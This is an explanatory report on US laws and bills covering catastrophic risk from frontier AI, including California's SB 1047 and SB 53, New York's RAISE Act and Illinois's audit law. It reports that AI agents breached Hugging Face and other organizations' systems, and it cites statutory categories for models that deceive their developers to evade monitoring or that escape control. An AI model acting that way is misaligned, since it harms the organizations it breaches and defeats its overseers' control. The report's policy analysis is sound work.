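# Laws and Bills on Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI in the United States

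## What the bills regulate and how they become law

Since 2024, American legislators have written laws and bills about the chance that one of the most capable AI models contributes to a single event that kills dozens of people or causes a billion dollars of damage. Three states have enacted such laws. California was first, in September 2025, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. Congress has enacted nothing comparable. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) reported that several bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan, were circulating in Congress, with no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final text.

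The three state laws and the main federal bill share most of their vocabulary, and California's definitions are the place to learn it.

### Computing power as the test

Under SB 53, a foundation model is an AI model that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. This includes the model behind a general chatbot but not a program that only reads X-rays. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, meaning elementary steps of arithmetic such as multiplications. The statute, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so that duties can begin before the model is finished. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million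 in the previous year.

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 526,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 of these chips running for a year or 40,000 for three months. Training runs fall short of the rated speed, so the true requirement is higher, though newer chips are also faster. In either case, a developer would need a large budget to reach the threshold and would not do so by accident.

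Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for basing a legal threshold on the amount of computing power used to train a model, even though the concern is what the model can do. Models tend to become more capable as developers use more computing power to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and so learn in advance whether a law applies, and the company that rents out the chips can check it. Because computing power costs money, the threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer who uses less to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Direct tests of dangerous capability would track risk better, but they are harder to carry out and can't be run until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler conclude that computing power should be used only as a first filter to identify which models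 deserve scrutiny, and that the choice of safeguards should rest on other evidence.

A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Refinements after the main training run can also add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The state laws address this second problem by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Heim and Koessler had advised against that, arguing that such work usually added only about 1% to the compute of the original run and that many different firms repeat it on the same model.

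A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that no known model had passed 10^26. That same month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model to do so by the estimate in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. Both projections are extrapolations from early 2025, and Epoch AI's scenarios for 2027 range from about 10 models to about 80. Still, a fixed threshold will almost certainly come to cover many models that are no longer near the frontier.

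The threshold may therefore need to change. Lowering it would cover smaller models that efficient training has made dangerous, while raising it would exclude older models that are no longer at the frontier. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes, up or down, every year from 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bipartisan bill in the House, would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. This would protect smaller firms from gradually coming under the law, but it would not address the risk from efficiently trained smaller models.

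Some bills use criteria other than the 10^26 test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million the year before. Bills that would ban superintelligence define it by what a system can do, which is match or exceed human cognitive ability across the board.

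### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California requires frontier developers to plan only for "catastrophic risk", which is defined by several conditions that must all hold.

The risk must be foreseeable and material, but nobody needs to have suffered harm yet. The risk can arise from developing, storing or using a model as well as from releasing it, so a model that never leaves the company can pose a catastrophic risk. The model does not have to be the sole cause of the harm, as long as it would "materially contribute" to it.

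The harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and injuries count together, so an accident with 10 people dead and 45 seriously injured would meet the threshold. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data presumably counts. The FRONTIER Act adds that a fall in the value of a company's equity does not count.

All of this harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped 2,000 unconnected swindlers steal $1 million each, the $2 billion total would probably fall outside the definition, because no single event reached the threshold. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act left out the words "single incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted in a comparison with the state laws. The bill that followed in July 2026 put them back.

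Finally, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The clause about human oversight covers an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that steals from a bank's accounts unsupervised, but probably not a criminal who directs a model through each step of the same theft, because a human is overseeing the conduct. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap for hacking by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It also replaces "expert-level" help in the definition with help that is not publicly available. A model's escape from control counts as a catastrophic risk only if harm above the threshold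 was a foreseeable result.

California's definition excludes three things: information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended the RAISE Act, repeats this definition almost word for word. Illinois's definition is much the same, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the state's thresholds "materially identical" to those of California and New York.

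This definition excludes bias, discrimination and the deception of consumers, which are the subjects of most state AI laws and proposals, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. It also excludes job losses, however many people lose work, and the death of one user whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. Other measures address some of these harms. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major federal bills on chatbots by June 2026, and Connecticut now requires employers who announce mass layoffs to tell the state whether AI played a part.

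### Five instruments

Having settled which models and which risks they mean, legislators have five main ways to act on them, and many bills combine several.

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which is its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to a government office. They are meant to help officials and the public spot problems early and hold the company to its commitments. Their weakness is that they rely on the company's account of itself. In an outside audit, someone with no stake in the result checks that account. Illinois requires large developers to have one, and the FRONTIER Act would have the government license private auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge whether a developer's controls are adequate.

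A government power to stop a model is meant to halt a danger that is already close. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce this power through emergency orders. Liability compensates people after they are harmed, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a financial reason to take care beforehand. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two liability bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, both aimed at hacking by AI agents. Supporters of prohibition think nobody could control certain AI systems, so no plan, audit or lawsuit would be enough. The leading example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas.

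### How a bill passes Congress

Some of the federal texts are discussion drafts, which a member of Congress publishes for comment and which have no formal standing until the member introduces them as bills. An introduced bill goes to one or more committees. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A committee can hold hearings, amend the text, and vote to send the bill on, but most bills end because the committee does nothing with them.

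A committee's approval does not guarantee a vote of the full House, because the majority party's leaders control the schedule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. A bill that reaches the floor needs a simple majority to pass.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. Final passage takes only a simple majority, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it, so in practice most bills need 60 supporters. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they would need at least four Republicans. Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote requirement through a procedure called reconciliation, which is why House Republicans attached a ten-year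 moratorium on state AI laws to one in 2025.

Both chambers must pass the same text, which then goes to the president. He can sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. AP reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry.

A bill also lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, whatever stage it has reached. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill with the same text, but it gets a new number and must start the process again. Representative Ted Lieu of California, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, has urged Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and 3 January. The bill was still in committee in late November.

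### Why the states moved first

State legislatures face fewer of these obstacles. In California, New York and Illinois, one party holds both chambers and the governorship, and the minority cannot require a supermajority like the Senate's 60 votes. Governors can still veto bills or demand changes. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The state enacted a milder law the next year. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. They had done so by March 2026, and the amended version closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

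Congress neither set federal rules nor agreed to override state laws with federal law (preemption), which left states free to regulate. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a handful concern catastrophic risk. California also had a particular reason to act because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

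### Main events, 2024 to December 2026

- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the original RAISE Act.
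- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, publish a draft of the Great American AI Act.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315.
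- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that an agent built on its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act; Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- September 2026: Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- September 2026: The heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary safety accord with Trump.
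- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of the next Congress.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan outlines a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand.

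## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the enacted SB 53

California first tried to regulate catastrophic risk through SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in late August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. SB 53 lets companies decide whether to release such a model, but requires them to publish their plans for managing the risk and report the most serious incidents to the state.

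### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. These thresholds depended on a developer's spending, not its revenue, so a well-funded start-up with no revenue would have had the same duties as Google.

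SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill did not define "mass casualties". Its definition of critical harm was broader than SB 53's equivalent, with a dollar threshold half as high, and a series of cyberattacks could count together.

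Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, including by well-resourced hackers. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing the tests it would run, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and protections that would satisfy its duty of reasonable care if they worked. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could ask for the full one.

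The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, because the developer could not switch them off. The developer had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

More duties applied before a company released the model or used it for anything beyond training and testing. The company had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the company could not release the model or use it internally, except for further training, testing or legal compliance.

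To check compliance, the bill would have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the findings. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Theft of model weights, or autonomous behavior that no user had requested, would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds.

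The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over violations. A violation that harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, as well as a court order even if no harm had occurred. The bill gave injured individuals no new right to sue.

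### The arguments over SB 1047

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists whose work helped lead to today's neural networks, supported SB 1047. The leading developers had already promised to test their models for catastrophic risks, and supporters thought the bill mostly made those promises legally binding. A company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it wants, and has a reason to if it falls behind a competitor. After the veto, Wiener said that companies building an extremely powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

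Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict and discourage them from publishing model weights for others to build on. OpenAI also opposed it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recounts that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing a state bill.

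Li's objection about published weights was serious. The bill would have required developers' tests to consider what others might do to a model after release, expressly including removing its safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can attempt that, often at little cost. If a model could help make a biological weapon once its safeguards were removed, its developer might have had no lawful way to publish the weights. Supporters saw preventing such releases as the bill's purpose, because nobody can recall published weights. Opponents feared that developers would also hold back harmless models, since no court had yet decided how much risk was "unreasonable" and the tests for it were immature.

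The bill would have limited the problem somewhat. A company that spent more than $10 million on a large fine-tuning run would have become the developer of the resulting model and taken on the developer's duties. The bill did not resolve the problem for cheaper modifications.

### The veto and the question of model size

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted. But he objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used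 in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where the technology was heading.

Some evidence supports his point about small models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes a 2022 experiment on an AI system for designing drugs. The researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially more lethal than any known agent. A specialized system like this almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Someone would still have to make and disperse a substance to use it as a weapon, but the experiment shows that a model doesn't have to be giant to have a dangerous capability.

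SB 1047 would not have covered a cheap model, however dangerous it was. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million cost requirement was fixed in the statute.

On the other hand, SB 1047 used size only to decide which developers had to examine their models. The ban on release depended on the risk a particular model posed. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar use of compute thresholds, as a first filter. The developer of a large but harmless model would still have had to pay for a protocol, tests and audits, though these would probably have cost little compared with the more than $100 million spent on training.

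Newsom's alternative of looking at where a system is used suits harms such as unfair hiring decisions. It works less well for weapons, because a general chatbot that can explain how to culture a pathogen is dangerous in any setting where someone who would misuse the answer can ask. The setting does matter for AI agents, since an agent with access to a power grid can do more damage than one without it.

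The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the governor's complaint, taken literally, was that the bill restricted too few models. That is a reason to pass a second law on small, specialized models, but a weak reason to have no law on large ones. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and imposes most of its duties only on large companies. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may require another law.

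The two decisions are consistent if one thinks a crude threshold does little harm when the duties attached to it are light. But in that case the main objection to SB 1047 was its heavy duties, and the choice of threshold was secondary.

### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, with Li as one of its leaders. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the group's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

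The reasoning behind SB 53 starts from what the Assembly committee calls an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act before they understand a risk may impose rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

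In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a more modest bill, to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Amendments then cut it back before the final votes in September. According to the Assembly committee, they were meant to address opponents' concerns, and they:

- removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
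- raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that result in actual harm;
- made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. Without the audits, much of the "verify" half of the working group's formula depends on companies reporting their own incidents and employees speaking up.

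Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying elsewhere that the law "does a little, not enough".

### What SB 53 requires companies to publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The statute, in AGORA's copy, lists ten subjects the framework must address. They include how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

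The law sets no standard for any of these. The Assembly committee notes that a developer need only explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risk, so a company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. But once a company publishes its framework, breaking it is a violation. This gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, since vague ones are harder to break. They can also change an inconvenient promise if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

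A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report covers basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains the same information. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why.

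Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a nonpublic summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another "reasonable schedule" and tell the office in writing.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

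### Which incidents companies must report

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (exfiltration is copying them out), but only for a frontier model and only where this "results in death or bodily injury";
2. Any "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. Any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
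4. Conduct by a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" in order "to subvert the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer", if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A frontier developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

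The definition excludes many incidents. If foreign spies copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft under the first item until someone was hurt. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, the incident would not meet the third item, and the loss would be too small for the second. The fourth item requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its own developer, not just an outside company. SB 1047 would have required a report on stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

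### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, but does not have to be right. Journalists are not among the listed recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

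An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This demanding standard matters because a company can usually find some other reason for firing someone.

The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident separately, to include incidents with models below the computing threshold and thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage. This widens the group of protected employees but does not add to what the company must report. California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations, still protects engineers and others who do not work on these risks.

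Only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53 for breaches of the publication and reporting duties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines apply only to large ones.

### The two bills compared

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | Outcome |
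|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Changed |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or, for some causes, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Narrowed |
| Safety plan | Before training, to a standard of reasonable care | Published framework with no set standard | Weakened |
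| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No rule | Dropped |
| Ability to shut down | Required | No rule | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year | No rule | Dropped |
| Report at release | Signed statement to the Attorney General within 30 days | Public transparency report | Replaced |
| Internal use | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Confidential risk summaries | Weakened |
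| Incident reports | 72 hours; no injury needed | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; most categories need actual harm | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors who work on risk | Employees who work on risk | Narrowed |
| Fines | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No rule | Dropped |
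| New oversight board | Yes | No | Dropped |
| CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Kept |

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas safety would require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. That is a little harsh, since a company violates the law if it does not carry out its published intentions. But the criticism is right about verification because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, the state has no systematic way to check whether a company is following its framework and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

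### SB 53 in force

According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though some without enough detail. The law made this practice enforceable when it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published a framework written for the new law in December 2025.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI disputes this. Such a dispute is hard to settle under SB 53 because the company wrote the framework and no auditor has examined what it did. The Midas Project cannot sue over this itself, since only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. No suit by the Attorney General appears to have become public by early December 2026.

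The first prominent test of the law's reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had hacked Hugging Face. Pho reports in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state judged the breach to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, probably because the September 2025 amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Further cases followed in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those either. Wiener told the site that narrowing the original bill had been a mistake. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

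OpenAI then asked for a stricter law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed SB 53 before its passage. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's own security controls. The monitoring requirement addresses what happened at Hugging Face fairly directly, but the state would still depend on each developer's account of its own models.

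Wiener said in February that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The state has since taken up auditing separately, in SB 813 and AB 1405. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that the state still has to decide how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

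Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the reporting system works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't tell how many, if any, the Office of Emergency Services has received. The office must publish anonymized annual summaries starting 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

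## State laws after SB 53: New York, Illinois and California's auditor laws

New York's legislature passed a bill stricter than SB 53 in June 2025, but Governor Hochul had it rewritten to resemble California's law. Illinois copied most of SB 53 and added a yearly outside audit. California then passed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires a company to hire one.

### New York drops its bar on release

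The RAISE Act lost its two strictest provisions, one before the legislature passed it and one after. As introduced, it would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version they passed in June 2025 still barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a prohibition similar to the one in SB 1047. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* summarizes critical harm as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damages.

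Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill's ban on release was open to that criticism because it depended on the word "unreasonable". Legislators had agreed with Hochul to replace the law's original article rather than define the word. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article, including the ban.

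The amendments also lowered the law's penalties and replaced spending on computing with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue to decide which developers it covers, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (BillTrack50, 2026). Some later summaries still describe the repealed version. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York a $100 million computing threshold and a 100-person harm threshold.

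The amended law still sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting a critical safety incident, 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. When an unaffiliated person has modified the model, the agreement quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lets the developer say in its report what it does not know. This helps a company that has published its model weights and cannot see what others do with them. New York's definition of an incident, like California's, mostly requires actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws, so the shorter deadline does not make more incidents reportable.

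New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to administer the law. The office will share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Large developers must file disclosure statements every two years and pay fees that fund the office. According to MultiState, the department can make rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it could require more disclosure without a new law. The department probably could not use that power to restore the bar on release. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

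### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Capitol News Illinois reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

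Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resembles SB 53. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer shortly before or any time after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

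The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements. That section requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to compare what the developer promised with what it did. The required audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section, so an auditor could find a developer fully compliant without checking whether it had told the state about every incident.

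The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of what it published, but it can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.

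The auditor needs experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets after Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency raised concerns.

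Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the company redact that version too. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

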